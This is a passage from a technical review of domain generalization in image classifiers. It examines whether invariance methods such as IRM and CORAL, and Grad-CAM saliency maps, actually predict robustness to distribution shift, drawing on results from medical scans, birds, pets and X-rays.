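| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This result is impressive because colour appears in the same pixels as shape, so a heatmap can't separate the two. No model that ignores colour can be expected to exceed 75% accuracy, and IRM got most of the way to that limit without anyone specifying that colour was the problem.

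*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) soon raised the main theoretical objections. It models data as having some features that are stable and some that vary with the environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right solution only if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer, its optimum relies partly on varying features, because this lowers the training loss. Holding out one of the four styles in PACS leaves three training environments, which is enough for at most two such dimensions, and pictures surely differ in style in more than two ways.

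In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that has a near-zero IRM penalty and matches the ideal invariant model on almost all the training data. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like a model trained the ordinary way. This proves that a low penalty does not guarantee robustness, although it doesn't show that training would produce such a model.

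Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a gap between the ideal form of invariant risk minimization and a simplified form, in which the shared head can only rescale the model's output. The penalty used in practice approximates the simplified form. Their example has two binary cues. The stable cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the other agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the training environments but only 10% in a new one. The table shows the squared loss (lower is better).

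| | Ordinary training | Ideal IRM | Simplified IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| New environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The simplified version does worse than ordinary training in exactly the situation it was meant for. Only the models' confidence gets worse, however. All three models give the same yes-or-no answers, which are right 90% of the time even in the new environment.

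Researchers have since proposed fixes. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that on one version of Colored MNIST, a modified objective reached a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRM under the same optimisation method, 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an oracle. On another version its loss was 0.64, only slightly below the 0.69 that results from guessing with equal probabilities.

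The linear theory recommends adding environments, but *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each further domain shrinks the set of features that are invariant across all of them. The model may then lose cues that work in most domains but not all.

### Stable features in medical scans

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, argue that even perfectly stable features limit accuracy. They divide the input into stable information Xₛ, whose link to the label Y is the same everywhere, and unstable information Xᵤ, whose link varies. They assume that Xᵤ always carries some information about the label that Xₛ lacks. It follows that in every environment e,

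Hₑ(Y | Xₛ, Xᵤ) < H(Y | Xₛ),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. A model that uses only the stable features has the same best possible performance everywhere, but in each environment some other model could do better.

The inequality compares the stable model with the best model for each environment, which may differ between environments. For example, bright tissue might indicate a tumour in one hospital, while dark tissue might indicate one in another. Brightness is informative in both, but a model can benefit from it only with information about which hospital the image came from. The theorem therefore shows that stable features leave information unused, but not that a single model can use that information in a hospital absent from its training data.

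Diaz and colleagues rely on experiments to answer this question. Their method, MaskGen, trains a network to outline organs, vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The network receives the scan and features from anatomix, a frozen model whose output changes little between types of scanner. During training, MaskGen randomly blanks out some of these inputs so that the network can't rely on the scan's brightness alone.

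They tested it on six datasets whose training and test data differ in scan type, site or disease severity. The table shows validation Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset and shift | Stable features only | Scan and features, no masking | Scan and features, 50% masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
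| BraTS, type of MRI | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| CoW, CT to MRI of vessels | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| HVSMR, severity of disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| PanDG, imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, hospital site | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the scan without masking helped on three datasets and hurt on the other three. With half of the inputs masked, the combination beat the stable features on five of the six, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. This supports the claim that invariance isn't enough, but anatomix may also lose fine detail for reasons unrelated to invariance.

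The same paper contains good evidence that stable features help. MaskGen scored higher on the test data than ordinary training on the scans alone for all six datasets, by 1.7 points for the prostate scans and 23.2 for the vessels, and it had the highest score of the ten methods on four of the datasets. Stable features seem to be a useful input, but a model whose features are all invariant may be less accurate than one that also keeps some unstable information.

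### Invariance methods against ordinary training

If invariance reliably produced robustness, methods that aim for it should beat ordinary training on new domains. The standard test is DomainBed, a suite of image datasets that each contain several domains. The 2020 study that introduced it found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat many specialised methods. More recent results on its datasets are mixed, but overall they don't favour the classic invariance methods.

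*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports almost no difference between IRM and ordinary training. Both scored 62.2% on PACS. IRM scored 74.5% against 74.3% for ordinary training on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, and 56.1% against 56.5% on Office-Home. The paper's own method, which adapts the kind of invariance to the data, scored between two and just over four points higher on each dataset. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, with the photographs in PACS held out, all three methods scored within 0.2 points of each other.

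Matching feature statistics has done no better. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran CORAL, which aligns the features' covariances across domains. On Office-Home, CORAL scored 67.3% and ordinary training scored 67.1%. On TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, CORAL scored 41.6% and ordinary training scored 49.0%. CORAL's published score on TerraIncognita was 47.6%, so the two CORAL results differed by about as much as CORAL and ordinary training did in the rerun.

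Some newer methods do report consistent gains. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025), a method that matches training gradients instead of features across domains beat ordinary training on every real dataset. However, the models were chosen using validation images from the test domain, which an engineer facing an unknown domain would not have.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods by training 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, with the same tuning procedure for every method. One of the methods, JAT, uses gradient reversal layers for adversarial alignment. The last column of the table is for a model trained on the target domain itself.

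| Task | Ordinary training | JAT | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 70.9% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

JAT was better on all four tasks, so adversarial alignment helped. It closed more than a quarter of the gap to the target-trained model on the kitchen videos, but only about 3% to 5% on the other tasks. If robustness depended mostly on invariance, one would expect JAT to close far more of the gap.

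Training on unlabelled target data doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2022 evaluation on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ordinary training.

### One target domain or any domain

Performing well on the one target a model adapted to is a different goal from robustness to unseen shifts, and the two can conflict. In Colored MNIST, a rule based on the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour is right 90% of the time on a target where colour agrees with the label that often, so it is the better choice if only that target matters. It is a bad choice if the target could be anything, because its accuracy could be as low as 10%.

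*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Invariant predictors have worst-case guarantees, but domain adaptation treats the target as fixed. When some target data are available, preparing for the worst case may reduce accuracy on that target.

Most of the adaptation papers discussed earlier, such as the one on DPTM, evaluate the model only on the target domain it was adapted to. Those results are weak evidence of how it would perform on any other domain, even if its features are called "domain-invariant".

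The usual way to test a model on unseen domains is to leave one domain out of training, test on it, and repeat for each of the others. High accuracy on a held-out domain, as in CAMO's tests on unseen types of disaster, shows that the model can handle at least one shift it wasn't trained for.

These tests still cover very few domains. In the PACS results from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, ordinary training scored 93.2% when photographs were held out, but only 37.6% on the hardest style. The average across the four styles, 62.2%, would be a poor prediction for a fifth, such as woodcuts. Testing on more pictures in the same four styles would make each score more precise but wouldn't improve that prediction much.

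Success on one kind of shift does not necessarily carry over to another. When Dong and colleagues blurred the videos of people, animals and cartoons, every method lost 8 to 13 points, and the method that ranked second on clean videos from held-out domains fell to seventh.

Held-out accuracy also can't show that invariance caused the success, since ordinary training often scores as high. Pretraining could also explain it. Dong and colleagues tested the largest of three CLIP models on the same videos without any training on the source domains, and it was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method. CLIP's training pictures came from the web and probably included many animals and cartoons, so these domains were hardly new to it, though they were new to the benchmark's other models. On the kitchen videos, which show everyday actions from the cook's point of view,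 the same CLIP model was right only 33.0% of the time, well below the 59.8% for ordinary training.

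## Experiments that compare maps with measured robustness

Papers that print Grad-CAM maps usually also report accuracy on shifted data, but few test whether the two are related. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for instance, compares maps from three training methods on Waterbirds and treats the new method's fuller coverage of the bird as showing that the method suppresses background correlations. Testing the relationship requires numerical measures of both the maps and robustness from the same models.

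Some researchers train models to produce better maps and then measure whether robustness also improves. Others compare maps across predictions or models without changing the training. The first design is stronger, because in the second a correlation between maps and robustness could come from another difference between the models, such as their size.

Two tests measure dependence on the background without using a map. In a background swap, the experimenter puts the object on a different background and counts how often the prediction changes. In a region-corruption test, the experimenter adds noise or blur to only the background or only the object and compares the accuracies. Adebayo and colleagues similarly added a hospital tag to X-rays to confirm that a model used it. Background swaps and region corruption both produce unnatural pictures, so a model may fail partly because its training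 data contained nothing like them.

### Pets on misleading backgrounds

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, built a set of cat and dog pictures in which the background predicted the species during training. They trained two models on it, both with extra supervision showing where the animal was:

- CAM-BCE trains the map directly. Its loss rises when the class activation map is low on the animal or high elsewhere.
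- The gate model has a small extra layer that gives each cell of the last feature maps a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the weights up on the animal and down elsewhere, and the network multiplies the features by them before pooling. Grad-CAM uses the features from before this step, so the training never optimises the map itself.

| | CAM-BCE | Gate model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total inside the animal's box | 61.5% | 34.8% |
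| Predictions changed by a background swap | 74% | 74% |

When Liang and colleagues tested the models on the animals alone, with cats and dogs equally common, accuracy was between 50% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve. CAM-BCE's maps were mostly on the animal, yet the model could hardly classify the animal without its background.

Liang and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures, which is an important gap. If a background swap had changed 95% of that classifier's predictions, the supervision would have helped somewhat. The gate model is also a weak counterexample, because almost two thirds of its map lay outside the box and a careful reader might have suspected that it used the background. The comparison between the two models is still informative, because CAM-BCE had nearly twice as much of its map on the animal, yet a background swap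 changed its predictions just as often.

A model can depend on the background even when its map highlights the animal, probably because the cells over the animal have receptive fields that extend into the background. Suppose a network has one cell over a dog and one over the grass. The dog adds 1 to the dog score. The grass adds 3 through its own cell and another 3 through the dog's cell, whose receptive field includes some of the grass. The map is then stronger over the dog, at 4 compared with 3, although the grass contributes 6 of the total 7.

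| | Dog's cell | Grass cell | Share of map on the dog | Score without the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before map supervision | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 57% | 1 |
| After map supervision | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The supervision removes the grass cell's contribution and produces a perfect map, but three quarters of the remaining score comes from grass. If the cat score is 2 on a neutral background, the networks trained with and without the supervision both misclassify the dog as a cat there. One could test this explanation by swapping the background and checking whether the activations in the animal's cells change.

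### Better maps of birds

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues used ordinary photographs of 200 bird species, without planting a shortcut. To score the maps, they drew a box around the part of each map above a threshold and counted a hit if the overlap (IoU) between this box and the bird's true box reached a required level. The score is the average hit rate for required levels of 30%, 50% and 70%, using the map threshold that gives the highest hit rate at each level.

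| Training | Map score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.4% | 74.9% |
| Gate model, backbone frozen | 59.7% | 73.1% |
| Gate model, boxes from other pictures | 61.9% | 73.4% |
| Gate trained, but not used to classify | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| Gate model | 71.5% | 74.8% |
| CAM-BCE | 76.9% | 73.7% |

The frozen-backbone control tests whether a new gate and head could have improved the maps without any change in the features. The new gate and head alone produced only about a tenth of the gain, so the birds' maps improved mainly because the features changed, although accuracy stayed about the same. In Chew and Wang's result, by contrast, an attention module on frozen features moved the maps almost entirely onto the object. Boxes from other pictures produced about a quarter of the gain, so some of the improvement came from learning where birds usually are.

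The same method gave a misleading result on Swin-T, a type of vision transformer. The model's map score rose from 28.0% to 89.6%, but Grad-CAM's gradients passed through the gate, and the gate left a pattern on the map. When Liang and colleagues blocked the gradient through the gate, without changing any prediction, the score fell to 25.6%, lower than with ordinary training. A large improvement in a transformer's maps can therefore come from how the gradient is calculated.

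To measure more directly what the bird classifiers used, the researchers applied heavy noise or blur to either the bird's bounding box or everything outside it. They used 1,000 test pictures and three training runs per method. Figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Accuracy with | Ordinary training | Gate model |
|---|---|---|
| Background corrupted | 71.1% ± 2.4 | 72.0% ± 2.7 |
| Bird corrupted | 4.8% ± 0.6 | 2.1% ± 0.6 |

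The gate model did 0.9 points better than the ordinary classifier when the background was corrupted, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. An earlier version of the method also did better over ten other types of corruption, with 73.3% against 72.0%. The ordinary classifier kept most of its accuracy without a clear background, so it hardly used the background as a shortcut, and supervising the maps had little room to improve it.

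The difference was clearer when the bird was corrupted. The gate model lost more accuracy, which fits the idea that it relied more on the bird. Liang and colleagues correctly treat this as a sign of greater sensitivity to the object. But it also means that the model with the better maps was less robust to a change in the object's appearance, which is the kind of change that occurs between photographs and sketches.

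### Penalising overlap with a shortcut's map

The strongest case that better maps can lead to better robustness is eX2L, the method by Medina and colleagues that penalises overlap between the map for the label and the map for a known shortcut. Each training step works as follows:

1. A batch of pictures goes through two ResNet-50s. One learns the label, such as a dog's breed, and the other learns the shortcut, such as the type of background.
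2. For each picture, the program computes the first model's Grad-CAM map for the true breed and the second model's map for the true background. It rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1.
3. It calculates how similar the two maps are.
4. It updates both models to lower the combined loss,

L(label) + λ₁ · L(shortcut) + λ₂ · similarity.

The program treats the gradients inside Grad-CAM as constants, so the penalty can change a map only through the activations. This avoids the slow calculation of second derivatives, but training still takes about twice as long as usual. The penalty acts on both the label model and the shortcut model, so training can reduce the overlap by moving either model's map.

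The best results came from measuring similarity as minus the average absolute difference between the maps,

−(1/n) Σᵢ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|,

where P and Q are the two maps and n is the number of cells. Suppose a picture has three cells, which show a dog, grass and sky. The label model's map is (1, 0.5, 0) and the shortcut model's is (0, 1, 0), so the similarity is −(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = −0.5. If the label model stops using the grass, the similarity falls to −0.67, which is the intended effect. But if it keeps using the grass and also starts using the sky at full strength, the similarity falls further, to −0.83. The formula rewards any difference between the maps, even in places that have nothing to do with the shortcut. Only the label loss works against this, and only if using the sky makes the predictions worse.

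Medina and colleagues tested the method on Spawrious, the generated dog pictures described earlier. In the hard version, each breed appears with two backgrounds in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.9% ± 2.5 | 84.1% ± 2.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 55.4% ± 9.3 | 87.6% ± 1.2 |
| Group DRO | 54.4% ± 1.4 | 90.3% ± 1.0 |
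| eX2L, absolute difference | 66.3% ± 8.7 | 88.1% ± 1.1 |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 64.3% ± 13.3 | 87.7% ± 1.0 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 54.1% ± 7.8 | 81.8% ± 2.1 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 46.1% ± 11.9 | 86.0% ± 2.4 |
| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 38.0% ± 36.1 | 87.7% ± 2.5 |

The best version, which used the absolute difference, beat ordinary training by 11.4 points on the hard test and beat gradient reversal by almost as much. With three runs each, the standard errors of these differences are about 5 and 7 points, so the result is promising but uncertain. Three of the five versions did worse than ordinary training, although all five penalised overlap between the same two kinds of map. Reporting the best of five probably inflates the result, but probably not by much, because the same version also had the highest worst-group accuracy of the five on Waterbirds and on coloured digits.

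### Did the maps cause the gain?

eX2L differs from ordinary training in more than its penalty. It also samples every combination of label and shortcut equally often. In Waterbirds, for example, a batch contains about as many waterbirds on land as waterbirds on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. Medina and colleagues compared this with random sampling while they were choosing a similarity measure. These are worst-group accuracies on validation data:

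| Dataset and similarity measure | Random sampling | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, absolute difference | 5.4% | 66.4% |
| Coloured digits, cosine | 8.5% | 64.1% |
| Waterbirds, absolute difference | 53.4% | 85.7% |
| Waterbirds, cosine | 18.1% | 85.7% |

Both columns include the penalty, so it can't explain the difference between them. With random sampling, none of the eleven measures they tried exceeded 23% on the coloured digits. They conclude that equal sampling is critical for eX2L. Equal sampling may also be sufficient on these two datasets. Training an ordinary classifier with equal sampling and no penalty would test this.

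Group DRO is the closest available substitute for that control, because it used the same sampling without the maps. Its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set was 86.0%, compared with 87.5% for the best version of eX2L. On the coloured digits, the accuracies were 63.8% and 67.6%, respectively. The maps can therefore account for only a few percentage points on either dataset.

On the hard Spawrious test, however, group DRO did no better than ordinary training, so equal sampling is unlikely to explain eX2L's gain there, and the penalty on the maps is the best candidate. But when Medina and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, worst-group accuracy on the same test was 34.4% with ordinary training, 47.7% with group DRO and 50.4% with eX2L. With the larger network, group DRO achieved 13.3 of eX2L's 16.0 points of improvement without penalizing the maps.

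The distances between feature distributions suggest that the penalty changed the features. The low MMD on Spawrious, reported earlier, could partly reflect the scale of the features, but results from Waterbirds partly answer that objection. In eX2L's features, the MMD was about 3,599 between the two classes of bird but only 20 between the two backgrounds. Shrinking all the features would have made both distances small. The distance between backgrounds was 144 with ordinary training and 128 with group DRO. Group DRO's features thus seem to have retained far more information about the background than eX2L's, but its worst-group accuracy was only 1.5 points lower.

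Two further checks would help isolate the role of the maps. One is to penalise overlap with the shortcut map of a different picture, much as Liang and colleagues used boxes from other pictures. If accuracy improved just as much, the position of the shortcut wouldn't matter. The other is to record the overlap between the maps in every run and see whether runs with less overlap have higher accuracy. The version with the Jensen–Shannon distance would suit this check because its accuracy on the hard test varied greatly across its three runs.

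The coloured digits are the most revealing case because colour and shape share the same pixels, so there is no reason for the two models' maps to differ. eX2L still came close to the 75% limit set by the noisy labels. Equal sampling easily explains this, because it makes red and green equally common for each label, which leaves colour with no predictive value. Medina and colleagues take maps that highlight the digits' edges as a sign that the model had learned stable features, but the edges are coloured too, so these maps can't show whether the model used shape or colour.

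### Other training methods that use explanations

Recent work on related methods supports a limited link between better explanations and robustness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares several ways to guide training with explanations when a shortcut is present in training and absent at test time. The gains were clearest when the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label, because the model trained without guidance relied on it most in that case. Some guidance objectives rarely helped. Guidance could also lower accuracy on data that still contained the shortcut, as expected when a model stops using a cue that works there. The paper concludes that such training is "not a general-purpose robustness booster".

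*CAMAL* (2026) uses outlines of the relevant objects to supervise a model's attention. The supervised model often generalised better than the same model without this supervision, but the size of the benefit varied with the architecture and the dataset. CAMAL generalised about as well as an earlier method of supervising attention, and the paper suggests that the method's main gains may be in the quality of the attention. Similarly, in the bird experiment, the map score rose by 13 points but accuracy didn't change.

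### Rice leaves and twelve maps

Adaptation papers usually use maps to explain why a trained model succeeds or fails, not to train it. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) tested whether this kind of diagnosis works by training classifiers on one of three collections of rice leaf photographs and testing them on another. One collection had white studio backgrounds, and the other two came from fields. The average F1 score, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms for each disease, fell from 0.72 within a collection to 0.44 across collections.

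If the classifiers failed because they relied on the background, one might expect the maps for wrong predictions to be brighter near the border of the picture. Paul drew Grad-CAM maps for six correct and six incorrect predictions and measured how bright each map was near the border, on a scale where a uniform map scores 1. The difference ran the other way, with an average of 0.875 for correct predictions and 0.765 for incorrect ones, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Of the 12 maps, 11 scored below 1. Paul concludes that Grad-CAM is unreliable for diagnosing domain shift with so few pictures, and he considers the reversal a more basic problem than the sample size.

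Twelve pictures are too few to establish even the direction of the difference. The standard deviations were 0.21 and 0.31, so the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.15. The data are compatible with incorrect predictions having a border score anywhere from about 0.4 lower to about 0.2 higher than correct ones. With six pictures in each group, a test would detect a true difference of one standard deviation only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 17 pictures per group, and detecting a difference half as large would take more than 60.

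A larger sample would not fix the design, though. A classifier that uses only the background is right when the background happens to match the label and wrong when it doesn't. Its maps would highlight the background in both cases, so the comparison would find no difference. The border of a picture is also only a rough stand-in for the background, since a leaf can extend to the edge and white background can appear around it near the middle.

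Paul also tested the effect of the background directly by blacking out everything except the leaf in both training and test pictures. The average F1 score across collections rose by 0.066 when the MobileSAM segmentation model found the leaves (p = 0.06), and by 0.040 with a simpler method based on colour (p = 0.32). If the larger estimate is right, removing the background recovered about a quarter of the loss. Segmentation errors may have hidden part of the benefit. This test is better evidence about the role of the background than the twelve maps are, because it measures how accuracy changes when the background is removed, although its result is also uncertain.

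### X-rays from two hospitals

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used several training methods, with ten runs of each, to test the common assumption that a model generalises badly when its maps miss the features an expert would use. They trained ResNet-18s to ignore everything outside a marked region, then measured accuracy and how well the maps matched the region. They used pixel-level maps from input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, but not Grad-CAM, so the results bear on Grad-CAM only indirectly.

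Three of their methods are the most useful to compare:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the region in every training picture, so that they carry no spatial information.
- ActDiff shows the network both the full picture x and the shuffled version x′, and adds the penalty λ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖, where h stands for the features. It pushes the network to produce the same features whatever surrounds the region.
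- GradMask penalises large gradients of the prediction with respect to pixels outside the region.

In the first task, which was synthetic, the model had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two. A small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer in training, but its position had the opposite meaning at test time. The ordinary model learned to use the box and got the test pictures completely wrong. Methods that moved the maps from the box to the crosses also improved generalisation. Masked training was an exception even in this task, because it generalised well although its maps still highlighted the box, which the model had never seen during training.

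The other two tasks used chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the healthy patients came from one source and 90% of the sick patients from another, and the test data reversed this. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones. The IoU measures the overlap between the input-gradient map and the marked region.

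| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On the heart X-rays, ActDiff and GradMask improved the maps greatly but the AUC only slightly. An ordinary model trained without the shortcut had an AUC of 0.93, so most of the loss in AUC caused by the shortcut remained. Masked training had the highest AUC and the worst maps. On the pneumonia X-rays, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its maps became slightly worse. GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. On both datasets, choosing the model with the best maps would have meant rejecting the one with the highest AUC.

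Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may also have been present inside the marked region. For the heart task, this region was a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, and X-rays from two hospitals can differ in contrast or sharpness across the whole image. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small samples and severe shifts.

The low overlaps on the pneumonia task may reflect the measure as much as the models. Even the ordinary model trained without the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.76, had an IoU of only 0.17. The boxes doctors had drawn around the pneumonia were small, so a map could improve by moving from the shoulders to the lungs and still miss the boxes. ActDiff's averaged maps did seem to shift towards the lungs.

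The gains also depended on validation data in which the shortcut was reversed, which the researchers used to choose each penalty's strength. When the validation data had the same shortcut as the training data and they set every penalty's strength to 1, ActDiff's AUC on the pneumonia task was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. GradMask and masked training still kept their advantage on the heart task. An engineer who doesn't know how the new domain will differ is closer to this situation than to having validation data with the shortcut reversed.

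### Foreground sensitivity in 2022

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) compared Grad-CAM maps with a direct test across a wide range of then-current models. They built RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with every object outlined. For the direct test, they froze each pretrained network, trained a new linear head on these classes, and added random noise to either the object or the background.

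Some models tolerate noise better than others wherever it is, so the raw gap between the two accuracies can mislead. They therefore defined relative foreground sensitivity as

RFS = (a_b − a_f) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_b is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_f the accuracy with noise on the object and ā the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. A model that scores 95% and 85% has an average of 90%, and its RFS is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. A model that scores 55% and 45% has the same gap but an RFS of only 0.1. A negative value means that noise in the background does more harm than noise on the object.

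RFS differed greatly between models. It was lowest in ResNets that had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to fool the network. These networks also lost a lot of accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, which supports the noise result. But the average overlap between the Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar across models, and the adversarially trained ResNets were among those with high overlap. A reader with only the maps would not have guessed that these networks were unusually sensitive to the background.

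One possible reason is that noise added to the background can harm a prediction even if the model did not rely on the background. Suppose a network recognises a dog entirely from the dog, but noise on the grass activates a channel that counts as evidence for a frog. The prediction may change, although the map of the original picture correctly left the grass blank. A Grad-CAM map shows which regions contribute to the current score, while the noise test measures the effect of a large change to the input, which is what matters for robustness to distribution shift.

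The maps were more useful for finding problems in particular classes. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the pictures by how poorly the map matched the object, and in the worst cases the maps highlighted water around ships and branches around birds. The noise test had also shown low foreground sensitivity for these two classes. As in the doctor–nurse experiment, the maps suggested a specific shortcut that a separate test could examine.

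### Why the results differ

The location of the shortcut explains much of the disagreement. In the synthetic pictures, the box and the crosses were in different places, and the crosses gave no information about the box's position. Moving the evidence from the box to the crosses therefore removed the shortcut, so maps and accuracy usually improved together. The backgrounds in Spawrious are also separate from the dogs, and eX2L's penalty seems to have contributed most there.

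This connection fails when a shortcut occupies the same pixels as the object. A penalty on where the evidence lies cannot separate a digit's colour from its shape, or the contrast of a hospital's X-rays from the heart they show.

The pet experiment shows that a map from the last layer of a deep network can fail to reveal a shortcut even when it lies outside the object and a person can easily point to it. The network could probably carry information about the background into the cells that cover the animal. Pixel-level maps avoid the coarse grid, but they have other faults, as the X-ray experiments suggest.

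The bird classifiers barely used the background, so better maps did not measurably protect them against background changes. Robustness is most likely to improve when a model relies heavily on a shortcut that is separate from the object, the training penalises that shortcut specifically, and the test data remove it.

Domain adaptation only sometimes meets these conditions. A shift from product pictures on white backgrounds to webcam pictures of cluttered desks may come close to meeting them. A shift from photographs to sketches is more like the coloured digits than the crosses, because the appearance of the object itself changes.
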